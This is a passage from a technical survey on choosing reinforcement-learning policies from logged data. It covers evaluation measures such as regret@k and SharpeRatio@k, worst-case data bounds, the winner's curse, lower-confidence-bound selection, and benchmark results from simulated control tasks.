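The best choice given the same evidence can also depend on the measure. Suppose an analyst knows that policy X is worth 50 and believes that policy Y is worth 60 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Choosing Y maximises the probability of picking the best policy, at 0.6. But its expected regret is 0.4 × 50 = 20, against 0.6 × 10 = 6 for X.

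Yang and colleagues estimate a probability distribution for each policy's value, draw many possible sets of values from these distributions, and choose the ranking that does best on average under the measure of interest. On a two-action task and a simulated robot arm, this method did better than ranking by the average estimate. Ranking by a lower bound almost always did worse than ranking by the average.

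### Whether rank correlation misleads

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov argue that Spearman's correlation is a poor guide to selection because it can fail to reflect which ranking errors matter. They compare two rankings of ten policies. The first reverses the five best policies and orders the rest correctly, so the best policy comes fifth, yet its correlation is 0.76. The second puts the two best policies first and second but reverses the remaining eight, and its correlation is −0.02. An operator would find the best policy with one live test using the second ranking, but would need five using the first. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov recommend plotting regret@k for every k instead, since the best method for scoring policies can change with the number an operator can test.

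The example shows that a ranking with a lower correlation can give a better choice. But it contains only ranks, and if the five best policies have almost the same value, ranking the best policy fifth loses very little value. The ranking with the low correlation also places the three worst policies among its top five. Regret@k doesn't measure this, but it matters if live tests can do harm. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that their approach doesn't consider the risks of testing.

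Rank correlation is still worth keeping because regret@1 depends on a single pick and can change abruptly. If A and B have scores of 80.1 and 80.0 and all the other policies are in the right order, lowering A's score by 0.2 raises normalised regret from 0 to 0.5, while Spearman's correlation falls only from 1 to 0.94. A single good pick is also weak evidence that a method works. A random order of six policies puts the best one first with probability 1/6, but reaches a correlation of 0.94 or more with probability only 1/120. Rank correlation and regret@k also indicate whether a score can find a promising subset of policies for closer examination, which is why Tang and Wiens keep them.

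A recent robotics study shows how far the measures can diverge. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) ranks checkpoints, copies of a policy saved at intervals during training, using a score based on how far their proposed actions depart from those in successful demonstrations. In simulation, it ranked 12 checkpoints from each of 80 training runs. The average Spearman correlation was 0.83, yet the top scorer was the best checkpoint in only 44 per cent of runs, against 8 per cent by chance. Most misses lost little value, with an average normalised regret of 0.08, and the best checkpoint was among the five highest scorers in 95 per cent of runs.

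Kim and colleagues also tested two older scores, the policy's ordinary training loss on held-out demonstrations and the off-manifold norm. The training loss picked the best checkpoint more often, in 31 per cent of runs against 25, but its average normalised regret was higher, at 0.24 against 0.15. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these results don't establish which score is better, but they show that the answer can depend on the measure.

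They also report the mean maximum rank violation, which combines order with value. For each candidate, it takes the largest difference in true value between that candidate and any other that the scores rank in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over the candidates. It is 13.3 for the top swap and 3.3 for the bottom swap, so it distinguishes two errors that have the same rank correlation. The reversed tail has the worst value of the three, 26.7, even though that order picks the best policy, because the measure, like the correlations, depends on the whole ranking and not only on the policy chosen.

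### The risk of testing a shortlist

Regret@k counts only the best of the k policies that an operator tests, but patients or customers have to live with all of them. The shortlists {A, B} and {A, F} both have a regret@2 of zero, although F earns a third of what B does. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore borrow a ratio that investors use to compare portfolios:

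SharpeRatio@k = (best true value in the top k − value of the behaviour policy) / (standard deviation of the true values in the top k)

The numerator is the improvement over the behaviour policy, the one already running. The denominator is the spread of values on the shortlist, used as a measure of the risk of testing it. If the behaviour policy is D, with a value of 40, then {A, B} scores (100 − 40)/20 = 3 and {A, F} scores (100 − 40)/40 = 1.5.

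*Risk-Return Assessments of OPE via SharpeRatio@k*, part of the documentation for the researchers' SCOPE-RL software, gives an example of two methods that score the same on the older measures. Both have a squared error of 11.3, a rank correlation of 0.413 and zero regret. The first method underrates some nearly optimal policies. The second overrates some poor ones and puts them on its shortlist, so its SharpeRatio@k is lower.

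However, the ratio can favor a worse shortlist. It divides by the standard deviation, which rises when one policy is much better than the rest, just as it does when one is much worse. In the A to F example, the shortlist {B, C} has a SharpeRatio@2 of (60 − 40)/5 = 4 and beats {A, B}, which scores 3, even though {A, B} has both a better best policy and a better worst policy. Adding the next-best policy to each shortlist removes the reversal in this example, with {A, B, C} scoring 2.8 and {B, C, D} 2.4. Kiyohara and colleagues found that results for k of three or less could differ sharply from those for larger k, and recommend testing at least four policies. With k = 1, the standard deviation is zero, so the ratio is undefined.

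The result also depends on the behaviour policy's value. If that value were 50 instead of 40, {A, B} would score 2.5 and {B, C} only 2. Kiyohara and colleagues regard this dependence as an advantage. In another of their examples, a consistently cautious scoring method is better than a random one when the behaviour policy is poor, but the random method is better when the behaviour policy is already good, because only the random method is likely to find a better policy.

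Kiyohara and colleagues compared the measures on seven simulated tasks, with ten trials on each. The best scoring method differed between SharpeRatio@5 and rank correlation in 36 of the 70 trials, and between SharpeRatio@5 and regret@1 in 59. On one task, in which a car has to climb a hill, a DICE method was best by squared error and regret, and FQE was best by rank correlation. By SharpeRatio@k, per-decision importance sampling was best with k = 4 and FQE was best with k = 7. These differences show that the choice of measure matters, but not that SharpeRatio@k is the right one. Someone worried about harm during testing could also report the worst true value on the shortlist, which is easy to interpret and doesn't penalise an unusually good policy.

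### Bad episodes

SharpeRatio@k uses each policy's average, so it misses a policy that usually does well and occasionally fails badly. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing true values with a tail-risk measure. **Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is a policy's average total reward over its worst episodes, for example the worst 10 per cent. The corresponding regret is

tail regret@k = (highest CVaR among all candidates) − (highest CVaR among the k highest scorers)

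Suppose policy A earns 110 in nine episodes out of ten and 10 in the tenth, for an average of 100, while the other policies earn their true value in every episode. Over the worst 10 per cent of episodes, A averages 10 and B averages 60. Choosing A therefore gives a tail regret of 50, although its ordinary regret is zero.

The analyst has to choose the size of the tail, and which policy ranks best may depend on that choice. Over the worst half of its episodes, A averages 90 and is again the best choice, while over the worst 20 per cent the two policies are equal. Smaller tails also need more data, since the worst 10 per cent of a hundred episodes per candidate is only ten episodes. As Kiyohara and colleagues point out, CVaR describes the worst cases but doesn't weigh them against the possible gains, so a study that reports it also needs an ordinary measure of value.

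### Small and uneven sets of candidates

A high correlation is weak evidence of a good ranking method when there are few candidates. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways. Only the correct order and the four that swap two adjacent policies have a Spearman correlation of 0.9 or more, so a random ranking reaches 0.9 with probability 5/120, or about 4 per cent. If a researcher tries 20 independent scores that are unrelated to true value, the chance that at least one reaches 0.9 is about 57 per cent. The standard deviation of the correlation for random rankings of n policies is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five policies, 0.33 for ten and 0.1 for 101.

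Reporting only the best of several runs has a similar effect. *HOPE* ran two existing methods, DualDICE with three random seeds and FQE with four stopping thresholds, and for each reported the run that agreed best with the true values. This favors the methods *HOPE* competes with, but an operator without true values couldn't choose the best run this way.

Candidates that are easy to recognise as bad can inflate the correlation, as in the bus study. Suppose five of ten policies are good and five are poor, and a score always separates the two groups but orders the policies within each group at random. Its average Spearman correlation is 0.76, yet it picks the best policy only one time in five. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect on real robots, where the off-manifold norm correlated moderately with success, mainly because it separated the early checkpoints from the rest. It could hardly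 distinguish the remaining checkpoints from one another. Checkpoints from one training run are especially prone to this, since any score that rises with training time will correlate with success if the policy improves steadily.

The measured agreement also depends on which policies researchers include. Jin and colleagues collected policies from three offline algorithms, then selected ten whose performance was evenly spaced from worst to best. This spacing removes near ties, so the order is probably easier to recover than it would be among ten well-tuned policies.

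Normalised regret depends on the value of the worst candidate, even if nobody would consider deploying it. Adding a seventh policy worth −300 to the top swap, correctly ranked last, lowers normalised regret@1 from 0.5 to 40/400, or 0.1, and raises the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.96, although the operator still loses 40. If A and B were the only candidates, normalised regret would be 1. Paine and colleagues divide by the value of the best policy instead, which gives 0.4 and removes the dependence on the worst. But their version falls to 40/200, or 0.2, if every policy earns an extra 100 for reasons unrelated to its decisions, while the version based on best minus worst stays at 0.5. Reporting regret in the original units as well avoids both problems.

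The set of candidates can also affect which scoring method appears best. Li's *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies one-step decisions about who should receive a treatment or marketing offer under a fixed budget. With three candidates, one of them random, and a shared log, a reward model picked the best policy 68 per cent of the time and importance sampling 57 per cent. With up to seven more competitive candidates, the rates were 34 and 32 per cent. The reward model had lower average normalised regret in the small set, while importance sampling had very slightly lower regret in the larger one.

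### Errors in the true values

The "true" values in these comparisons are usually estimates too. Paine and colleagues and Jin and colleagues ran each policy for 100 episodes. Kim and colleagues used 200 attempts per checkpoint in simulation and 30 on real robots. If a robot succeeds half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points after 200 attempts and 9 after 30. If two policies with true success rates of 60 and 50 per cent each make 30 attempts, the worse one will score higher about 18 per cent of the time, and they will tie about 8 per cent of the time.

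Because measured success rates are noisy, even a score that ranked policies perfectly by true value would miss the apparent best policy in some trials. In an extreme case where ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, the apparent best and worst would typically be about 28 percentage points apart after 30 attempts each. Any score unrelated to this noise would then have a normalised regret of about 0.5 on average, even though the checkpoints are equally good. With 200 attempts each, the apparent gap would shrink to about 11 points, but the normalised regret would still be about 0.5.

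More attempts reduce this noise, but they don't remove errors that the reference values and the scores share. Some of Li's datasets have exact true values, but for those from randomised trials, the reference value is an importance-weighted estimate from data that the scoring methods also use. The reward model selected better policies on the datasets with exact values, while importance sampling appeared better on the trial data. Li attributes the reversal to alignment between the reference values and the scores, and treats only the results with exact values as evidence for one method over the other.

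## What theory proves about selection from logged data

A proof can cover every task of a given kind, whereas an experiment tests a score only on particular policies and tasks. Worst-case proofs show that some policy selection problems need more logged data than anyone could collect, whatever the method. Other results are more useful in practice because they show which logs and candidate sets make a good choice likely.

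### Accurate estimates give good choices

Choosing the policy with the highest score works when every score is accurate. If each score is within 3 of the policy's true value, the chosen policy's true value is at least its score minus 3. That score is at least as high as the best policy's score, which is at least the best true value minus 3. The chosen policy's true value is therefore at most 6 below the best. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues state the general result that estimating every candidate's value to within ε/2 is enough to choose a policy within ε of the best.

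All K candidates' estimates have to be accurate on the same log. If each estimate fails with probability at most δ/K, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. For estimators whose large errors are very rare, the number of episodes needed grows with log(K/δ). With δ at 5 per cent, that logarithm is 5.3 for ten candidates and 9.9 for a thousand, so a hundredfold increase in candidates less than doubles the number of episodes. Liu and colleagues consider this increase negligible in ordinary hyperparameter searches. If the analyst can only bound the variance of the errors, the same argument requires a number of episodes proportional to K. Estimates that depend on a few enormous importance weights are closer to this case.

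### Using a selector to estimate values

Liu and colleagues prove that selecting among policies is, in the worst case, as hard as estimating their values, even though selection needs only the order of those values. They show how to turn any reliable selection method into an estimation method.

A policy π has an unknown value between 0 and 100. An analyst creates a new problem by adding one decision to the start of the original. "Stop" ends the episode with a known reward r, and "continue" leads into the original problem. One candidate policy stops, so its value is r. The other continues and then follows π, so it has the same value as π. Because the analyst knows what the extra decision does, they can add its transitions to the log without collecting new episodes.

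The analyst then runs the selector on these two candidates. If it picks "continue", π is worth at least about r, and if it picks "stop", π is worth at most about r. Each answer halves the range in which the value can lie. Suppose π is really worth 62, and the selector always returns a policy within 2 of the better one. The search might go like this:

| Reward r for stopping | Selector's choice | Remaining range for π's value |
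|---|---|---|
| 50 | continue | 50 to 100 |
| 75 | stop | 50 to 75 |
| 62.5 | stop | 50 to 62.5 |
| 56.25 | continue | 56.25 to 62.5 |
| 59.38 | continue | 59.38 to 62.5 |
| 60.94 | continue | 60.94 to 62.5 |

The estimate is 61.7, the midpoint of the last range. When r was 62.5 or 60.94, the two candidates were less than 2 apart and the selector could have returned either, so each end of the range may be off by up to 2. The estimate is off by at most 3, one and a half times the selector's tolerance. If each of the six answers has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the estimate fails with probability at most 6 per cent.

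A selector that needed few episodes on every problem could therefore be used to build an estimator that also needed few. No such estimator exists, so every selector needs many episodes on some problem.

### The exponential lower bound

To quantify how hard estimation can be, Liu and colleagues use a problem where, at every step, one action leads onward and all the others lead to a dead end with no reward. Only the last step can give a reward, which is decided by a coin flip. The problem has two versions, which differ slightly in the coin's chance of winning. The onward action is always the one that the behaviour policy takes least often, so its probability is at most one divided by the number of actions, however the policy explores. Very few logged episodes therefore reach the last step, but an analyst needs many that do to tell the two versions apart.

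The resulting bound is that any method that reliably chooses a policy within ε of the best needs, on some problems, at least on the order of

A^(H−1) / ε²

episodes, leaving out logarithmic factors. Here A is the number of actions in each state, H is the number of decisions in an episode, and ε is the acceptable loss in true value. With two actions, 20 decisions and an ε of 0.1, where the final reward is 0 or 1, this comes to about 52 million episodes, ignoring constants. Each further decision doubles it.

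The bound also applies to fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). In the earlier five-decision task, FQE could combine evidence from different episodes because every episode went through all five decisions. Here, a single wrong action leads to a dead end, so the later states rarely appear in the log.

The bound applies to the worst problem, and many real problems are much easier. It requires a candidate that takes the behaviour policy's rarest action at every step, so it is of little use for judging candidates that stay close to the behaviour policy. Selection can also be easy when estimation is hard. This is trivially true when the candidates have equal value, but it can also happen when their values differ. Two bus-holding policies might differ only at the first ten stops, where the log has good coverage, and then follow the same rule with long holds that the log never contains. The log is then not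 enough to estimate either policy's value, but it can still show which policy is better if the early differences have little effect later in the route. Selection is also easy when the candidates' values are far apart. If two policies are worth 90 and 10, errors of 30 in both scores cannot reverse their order.

### Conditions that make selection feasible

Avoiding the exponential data requirement takes assumptions about the log, the candidates or the environment. Importance sampling (IS) needs the weakest assumption, that the behaviour policy sometimes takes each action a candidate would take in every state the candidate would reach. The scores then become accurate with enough data, but the weights can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

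FQE needs stronger conditions, and in return the number of episodes grows only as a power of the horizon. One condition is that the log covers every candidate. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results of the form "with high probability, the policy is within ε of the best". He finds that most of them fit a common pattern:

episodes ≈ coverage ratio × complexity × power of H × 1/ε² × log(1/δ)

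The coverage ratio is the largest ratio in the earlier definition of coverage, and complexity describes the environment or the functions used to model it. Steier offers the pattern as a guide to reading the literature, not as a theorem. It implies that doubling the coverage ratio roughly doubles the episodes needed, and halving ε quadruples them. If the ratio is infinite, there is no guarantee without further assumptions.

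The other condition concerns the **function class**, the set of functions that the regression in FQE can produce. FQE can fail even when this set contains each candidate's correct Q-function, a property known as **realizability**. In a textbook example, two states, X and Y, have one action each. X leads to Y, Y leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. Every function in the class gives X some value w and Y the value 2w, so realizability holds because w can be zero. Suppose the log contains X and Y equally often, the discount factor is 0.9, and FQE starts from w = 1. The target for both states is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, and the best fit to these targets multiplies w by 1.08 each round, so w reaches about 2,200 after a hundred rounds.

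FQE fails here because the targets for X and Y are equal, while the function class always makes Y's value twice X's. More data would not help, and coverage is already good, with a ratio of at most 1.8 for episodes that start in X. FQE therefore needs **Bellman completeness**, which means that for any function in the class, the average targets computed from it must also form a function in the class. A table with a separate value for each state has this property, and using one makes both values shrink towards zero. Che reports a related result for training policies from logged data. Even when several other assumptions hold, it is not enough for the function class to represent the value function of a single policy.

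An analyst can rarely confirm these conditions from the log. The coverage ratio depends on states that the candidate would visit, and Steier notes that completeness can seldom be checked in practice. He suggests watching for warning signs, such as errors on held-out data that grow with the horizon, and not deploying a new policy when estimates of coverage are poor. Liu and colleagues use a cruder safeguard in their own version of FQE. They reject any candidate whose score exceeds the largest possible total reward by more than a set margin. This catches an estimate that diverges, as in the example above, but not one that is too high by a believable amount. Selection by Bellman error requires further conditions, including coverage of an optimal policy.

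### Errors that candidates share

For an ordinary set of candidates, the chance of ranking two policies wrongly depends on the error in the difference between their scores. If one policy is better by 2, the scores reverse the order only when the worse policy's error exceeds the better one's by more than 2. The variance of that difference is

Var(e₁ − e₂) = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose both standard deviations are 5 and the errors are normal. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 7.1, and the scores misorder the pair 39 per cent of the time. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 2.2 and the misordering rate to 19 per cent. Each score is just as inaccurate as before.

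Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, apply this to recommender systems, where a company usually wants to know whether a new policy is better than the current one. They estimate the difference directly by giving each logged reward the weight

[π_new(a|s) − π_current(a|s)] / b(a|s)

where b is the behaviour policy. In situations where the two policies agree, the weight is zero and the reward adds no noise. The estimated difference equals the gap between two separate IS scores, but the analyst can calculate a confidence interval for the difference itself. Take errors with standard deviations of 5 and a correlation of 0.9, and two scores that are 10 apart. The separate 95 per cent intervals extend 9.8 in each direction and overlap, whereas the interval for the difference extends only 4.4 and excludes zero. In simulations with 5 to 15 actions, Jeunen and Ustimenko detected real differences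 more often with such intervals than by checking whether two separate ones overlapped.

The correlation between two candidates' IS errors depends on how often they choose the same actions. Consider one-step decisions between two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses by a coin flip and all rewards are close to 1. If two candidates agree in 90 per cent of states, the errors of their plain IS scores have a correlation of about 0.8. If they agree in half the states, the correlation is about zero, and if they never agree, it is about −1. In the earlier task with actions L and R, "always L" and "always R" never agree, so each extra R in the log raises the score of "always R" and lowers the score of "always L".

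Other methods also produce errors that the candidates share, but for different reasons. If the analyst runs all the candidates in one learned simulator, a mistake about something they all encounter, such as traffic on a bus route, affects every score in much the same way. FQE and the DICE methods fit new functions for each candidate, so each estimate has some error of its own in addition to the error they all share from whatever is unusual about the log. Critics left over from training probably share less error, because each was learned in a separate run with a different policy.

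Value estimates for snapshots from one training run tend to share more error than estimates for policies from different algorithms, but similar policies also have similar true values. In the coin-flip example, suppose the log holds 1,000 decisions and the better candidate earns 0.2 more wherever the two disagree.

| Share of states where the candidates disagree | True gap | Chance of misordering them |
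|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.08 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.02 | 16% |
| 2.5% | 0.005 | 31% |

As the candidate policies become more alike, the error in the estimated difference between their values shrinks, but the true difference shrinks faster. Near-identical policies therefore remain hard to rank, although choosing the wrong one loses little value.

### The winner's curse

The highest score among several policies tends to be too high, even if each score is unbiased, because a policy is more likely to come first when its error is positive. Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse, and the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler call it the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest case, in which three alternatives are all worth zero, the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the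 highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten equally good policies, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and with a hundred, by about 2.5.

Shared errors reduce the overstatement. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of errors, it falls from 1.5 standard deviations to about 0.5. Differences in true value also reduce it, because a policy that is clearly better than the rest can rank first without a favorable error. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports simulations in which the overstatement became smaller as the true values moved apart.

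The curse doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. If every candidate's error has the same distribution, the highest scorer is still the best guess, and the analyst just overestimates its value. The choice suffers when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose there are ten candidates with independent normal errors. The best has a true value of 12 and an error standard deviation of 1, because the log covers it well. The other nine have true values of 10 and error standard deviations of 5. At least one of the nine nearly always outscores the best policy, which ranks first only about 3 per cent of the time. A random choice would pick it 10 per cent of the time.

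*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how an optimiser exploits a reward model's errors, even when the model is very accurate on its training data. Importance sampling on a held-out part of the log gives an estimate of the resulting policy's value that those errors don't inflate. But if an analyst scores a hundred policies on the held-out data and picks the highest, the winning score tends to be too high, because the same data were used to choose the winner. An unbiased estimate of the winner's value needs a third part of the log that was not used for training or selection.

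Using separate data for evaluation does not remove the bias of a biased model. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) considers an analyst who optimises a policy against one reward model and evaluates it with another, each trained on its own data, and the evaluation remains biased. In the earlier dose example, no part of the log contains dose 3, so a straight line fitted to any part of it predicts the same excessive reward.

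### An unbiased score that usually picks the worse policy

Importance sampling can pick the worse policy more than half the time, even with only two candidates. In the L/R task, plain IS picked the worse policy on the 35 per cent of logs that contained no R. If the behaviour policy's probability of choosing R falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the share of such logs rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The score of "always R" still averages 2, but it is zero on most logs and 4 or more on the others.

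Doroudi and colleagues define a selection method as fair if, whenever it makes a choice, it is at least as likely to choose the best policy as any other. Plain IS would choose correctly given a large enough log, but it can be unfair at any fixed log size. In the L/R task with ten episodes, it becomes unfair once R's probability drops below about 0.067. For a task with two actions and 50 decisions, where only one sequence of actions earns a reward, they calculate that IS would need over 10¹⁴ episodes to be fair.

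Even an operator who runs both policies can pick the worse one more often than not. Suppose one policy always earns 0.3, while the other earns 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The second earns more on average, 0.4, but after one run of each it looks worse 60 per cent of the time. Rare large rewards cause this error, and in off-policy evaluation large importance weights can cause it even when the rewards are ordinary.

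Doroudi and colleagues prove that choosing between two policies by plain IS is fair if

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ ≤ |J₁ − J₂| × √(2n / ln 2)

where w₁ and w₂ are the largest weights an episode could have under each policy, V₁ and V₂ are the largest total rewards each could earn, J₁ and J₂ are the true values, and n is the number of episodes. For the original L/R task, this guarantees fairness from 155 episodes. For the five-decision version the figure is about 14 billion. The condition is far stricter than necessary, since seven episodes are actually enough in the one-step task. It also depends on the true gap, which the analyst doesn't know.

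Doroudi and colleagues also propose a rule that picks a policy only when the difference between the IS scores exceeds a margin based on the largest possible weights, and otherwise declines to choose. In the one-step task with ten episodes, the difference would have to be about 9 to ensure that the rule picks the wrong policy at most 5 per cent of the time. The rule would then decline to choose on 99.8 per cent of logs. They acknowledge that such bounds are too loose for most practical use.

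A less cautious remedy for the bias towards short episodes applies weighted importance sampling separately to episodes of each length, then combines the results. This removed the bias in an example where episode length did not depend on the policy. In another task, one policy's episodes lasted five times as long as the other's, and weighting the results by how often each length appeared in the log was still unfair. Weighting them by an estimate of how often the candidate policy would produce each length did much better, but it was still unfair when the policies' values were fairly close.

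Being unbiased is therefore a poor reason to prefer a score for selection. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (Li, Munos and Szepesvári, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion about estimation. It compares IS with a simple regression estimate, which uses the average logged reward of each action and zero for an action that never appears. The regression estimate is slightly biased. In the original L/R task with ten episodes, its mean squared error for "always R" is about 1.4, against 3.6 for IS. With a hundred episodes, the figures are 0.0001 and 0.36. The paper proves that the ratio of IS's error to the best achievable error can be arbitrarily large. For the regression estimate, this ratio has an upper limit that depends on the number of actions.

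Their lower bound also shows how much of the error comes from the log. If rewards can be anything from 0 to 2, every estimator has a mean squared error of at least 0.35 for "always R" in some version of this ten-episode task, because R is so often missing from the log.

### The case for and against caution

When some scores are noisier than others, the analyst can account for the noise when ranking policies. The usual way is to rank them by a **lower confidence bound**, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each score. An **upper confidence bound** adds the allowance instead. A third option is to start with a prior belief about the candidates' values and update it with the log. This produces a **posterior**, a probability distribution for each policy's value, whose mean lies closer to the prior average when the score is noisy.

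The table shows the probability that each rule picks the best of ten candidates, one worth 12 and nine worth 10. In one case, the log covers the best policy well, so the error in its score has a standard deviation of 1, while the errors in the other scores have a standard deviation of 5. In the other case, the standard deviations are swapped. The bounds are two standard deviations from the score, and the prior has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.

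| Rank by | Best policy well covered | Best policy poorly covered |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3% | 54% |
| Lower bound | 80% | 7% |
| Upper bound | 0% | 95% |
| Posterior mean | 74% | 14% |

No rule does well in both cases, and a general result explains why. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) study a choice among several actions, each tried a fixed number of times in the log. For any selection rule, the largest expected loss over all problems with the same counts is at least about 1/√n, where n is the count for the least-tried action. Choosing by the score, its lower bound or its upper bound achieves this minimum, apart from logarithmic factors. If all the counts are equal, the three rules make the same choice, because the bounds adjust every score by the same amount. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no method is best in every environment.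 Any method that does as well as possible in one environment loses arbitrarily many times more than necessary in another.

The argument for caution is that its guarantee needs less from the log. With average rewards between 0 and 1, the expected loss from choosing by lower bound is at most

Δᵢ + √(8 log(k/δ) / nᵢ) + δ

for whichever action i makes this smallest, where Δᵢ is how much worse that action is than the best. One good, well-covered action is enough. If there are ten actions, and one that is 0.02 worse than the best appears 10,000 times in the log, setting δ to 0.01 limits the expected loss to about 0.10, however little data there is on the other nine. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, extends the principle to policies. Choosing by a valid lower bound can compete with any policy that the log covers well, whereas methods that trust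 the estimates need coverage of every policy.

The upper-bound rule succeeds only if the log covers every action worse than some good one, which Xiao and colleagues consider a much rarer situation. If five of ten actions, picked at random, are well covered, the lower-bound rule has the better guarantee at least 99.6 per cent of the time. That figure compares guarantees, not losses, and real logs do not cover actions at random. A log from a poor behaviour policy might cover mostly bad actions. In simulations with 100 actions, the lower-bound rule did better when the log had plenty of data on a good action, and the upper-bound rule did better when it had little data on the near-optimal actions and plenty on the rest.

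Which choice is cautious also depends on what the analyst wants to avoid. Suppose the value of policy X is known to lie between 5 and 6, and that of policy Y between 4 and 12. The lower-bound rule selects X because its guaranteed value is higher, and a hospital that must not fall below its present standard of care has reason to prefer it. But choosing X could forgo as much as 7 in value, compared with at most 2 for Y. An analyst who wants to limit the worst possible regret would therefore choose Y, and a company that can easily withdraw a bad policy has reason to do the same.

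Selection also depends heavily on how tight the bounds are. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* compares several bounds on sets of four candidates, and selecting by the tighter ones found the best policy more often. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) derives a bound from an imaginary series of bets. A gambler bets, one logged reward at a time, that a policy's value is above some figure m. If the value is m or less, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. So if bets on the log multiply the stake by 20, the analyst can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the value is above m. The highest m that passes this test is the lower bound. The method suits importance-weighted rewards because it works for any quantity that can't be negative, however large.

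Lower bounds that lack a guarantee can make selection worse. *Candidate-Set Sensitivity of Proximal Pessimistic Policy Selection* (2026) examines logs in which the recorded actions depended on something the log omits, such as a symptom that a doctor reacted to but didn't write down. Its main tests use cautious scores that are not certified lower bounds. Adding this caution could worsen the choice even when the fitted models stayed the same, and the result depended on whether the candidates included a policy trained to imitate the log. An extra candidate does harm if it is worse than the previous winner but ranks first because its score is too high or the previous winner's is too low. A cautious rule will tend to favour a policy that imitates the log, because that policy's score is likely to be lowered only slightly for uncertainty.

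Yang and colleagues use BayesDICE to match a ranking to the analyst's chosen measure, based on the whole posterior over policy values. BayesDICE learns a probability distribution over the occupancy ratios that other DICE methods estimate, favouring ratios that are nearly consistent with the logged transitions. Each sample from this distribution gives one possible value for the policy, and many samples give the posterior. In 200 repeated trials per task, the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The full search for the best ranking considers every possible order, and ten policies have 3.6 million.

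Under regret@1, this search does no better than choosing the policy with the highest posterior mean. Expected regret is the expected value of the best candidate minus the expected value of the chosen policy, and the first term is the same whatever the analyst chooses. The full posterior is useful for other aims, such as maximising the chance of picking the best policy or choosing a shortlist. Lower bounds performed poorly in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but this result comes from only two tasks, so it does not contradict the theoretical case for caution on logs with very uneven coverage.

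BayesDICE treats the candidates' posteriors as independent and so ignores shared errors, which can lead to a poor shortlist. Suppose policies A and B are almost identical, each with a posterior mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and policy C has a mean of 9 and the same standard deviation. An operator will test two of them and keep the better one. If the values of A and B were independent, the better of the two would be worth 11.7 on average, compared with 11.2 for A and C, so the method would choose A and B. But A and B have nearly the same true value, so testing both gives an expected value of only 10, which is worse than testing A and C.

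## Experiments in simulated control tasks and games

Simulated robots and games make it easiest to check how often scores from logged data are misleading, because researchers can run every candidate policy and measure its true value accurately. The results range from nearly perfect rankings to policy choices no better than random.

### An encouraging start

Paine and colleagues reported some of the best results in 2020. Their ten tasks ranged from swinging up a pole to steering a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom past obstacles using only images from its own camera. Each task had 256 candidate policies. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the logged actions, produced 64 of them. Critic-regularised regression (CRR), which also imitates the log but favours actions its critic rates highly, produced 128. The other 64 came from D4PG, which trains a policy to choose whatever action the critic rates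 highest, whether or not the log contains anything like it.

All three algorithms trained their critics with the same update rule on the same log and differed only in how they trained the policy. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of whether policies that stay near the data are easier to rank.

On the humanoid tasks, the critics learned during training overrated D4PG's policies so badly that these policies scored highest although they were the worst. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) ranked policies better. On most tasks, its average value at the initial states had a rank correlation with true value above 0.9, both among behaviour cloning policies and among CRR policies. Regret@5 was often close to zero for both groups. The correlation was still low for D4PG's policies on the humanoid tasks. It was also low across all 256 candidates, because a group of badly overrated policies distorts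 the ranking of the whole set. An operator with a similar problem would do better to exclude such policies than to rely on the score to identify them.

Other ways of scoring policies with a Q-function ranked them no better than the average value at initial states. Averaging over all logged states gave slightly worse rankings, and temporal-difference error gave poor ones. Soft off-policy classification did worse than the initial-state value on nearly every task, even though Paine and colleagues tried several success thresholds and reported the best.

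Some of the 64 policies from behaviour cloning had probably learned very little, which would inflate the high correlations. The policies came from eight combinations of network size, depth and learning rate, each trained for eight different lengths of time, and the combinations included a small network with a learning rate a hundred times lower than the alternative. The low regret is better evidence that FQE could find good policies.

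### The same methods with better and worse coverage

Fu and colleagues published a broader test the following year, the Deep Off-Policy Evaluation benchmark (DOPE). It supplies 10 to 96 candidate policies per task, and they ran each policy for at least 1,000 episodes to measure its true value. They tested eight methods of six kinds, including two versions each of FQE and model-based evaluation.

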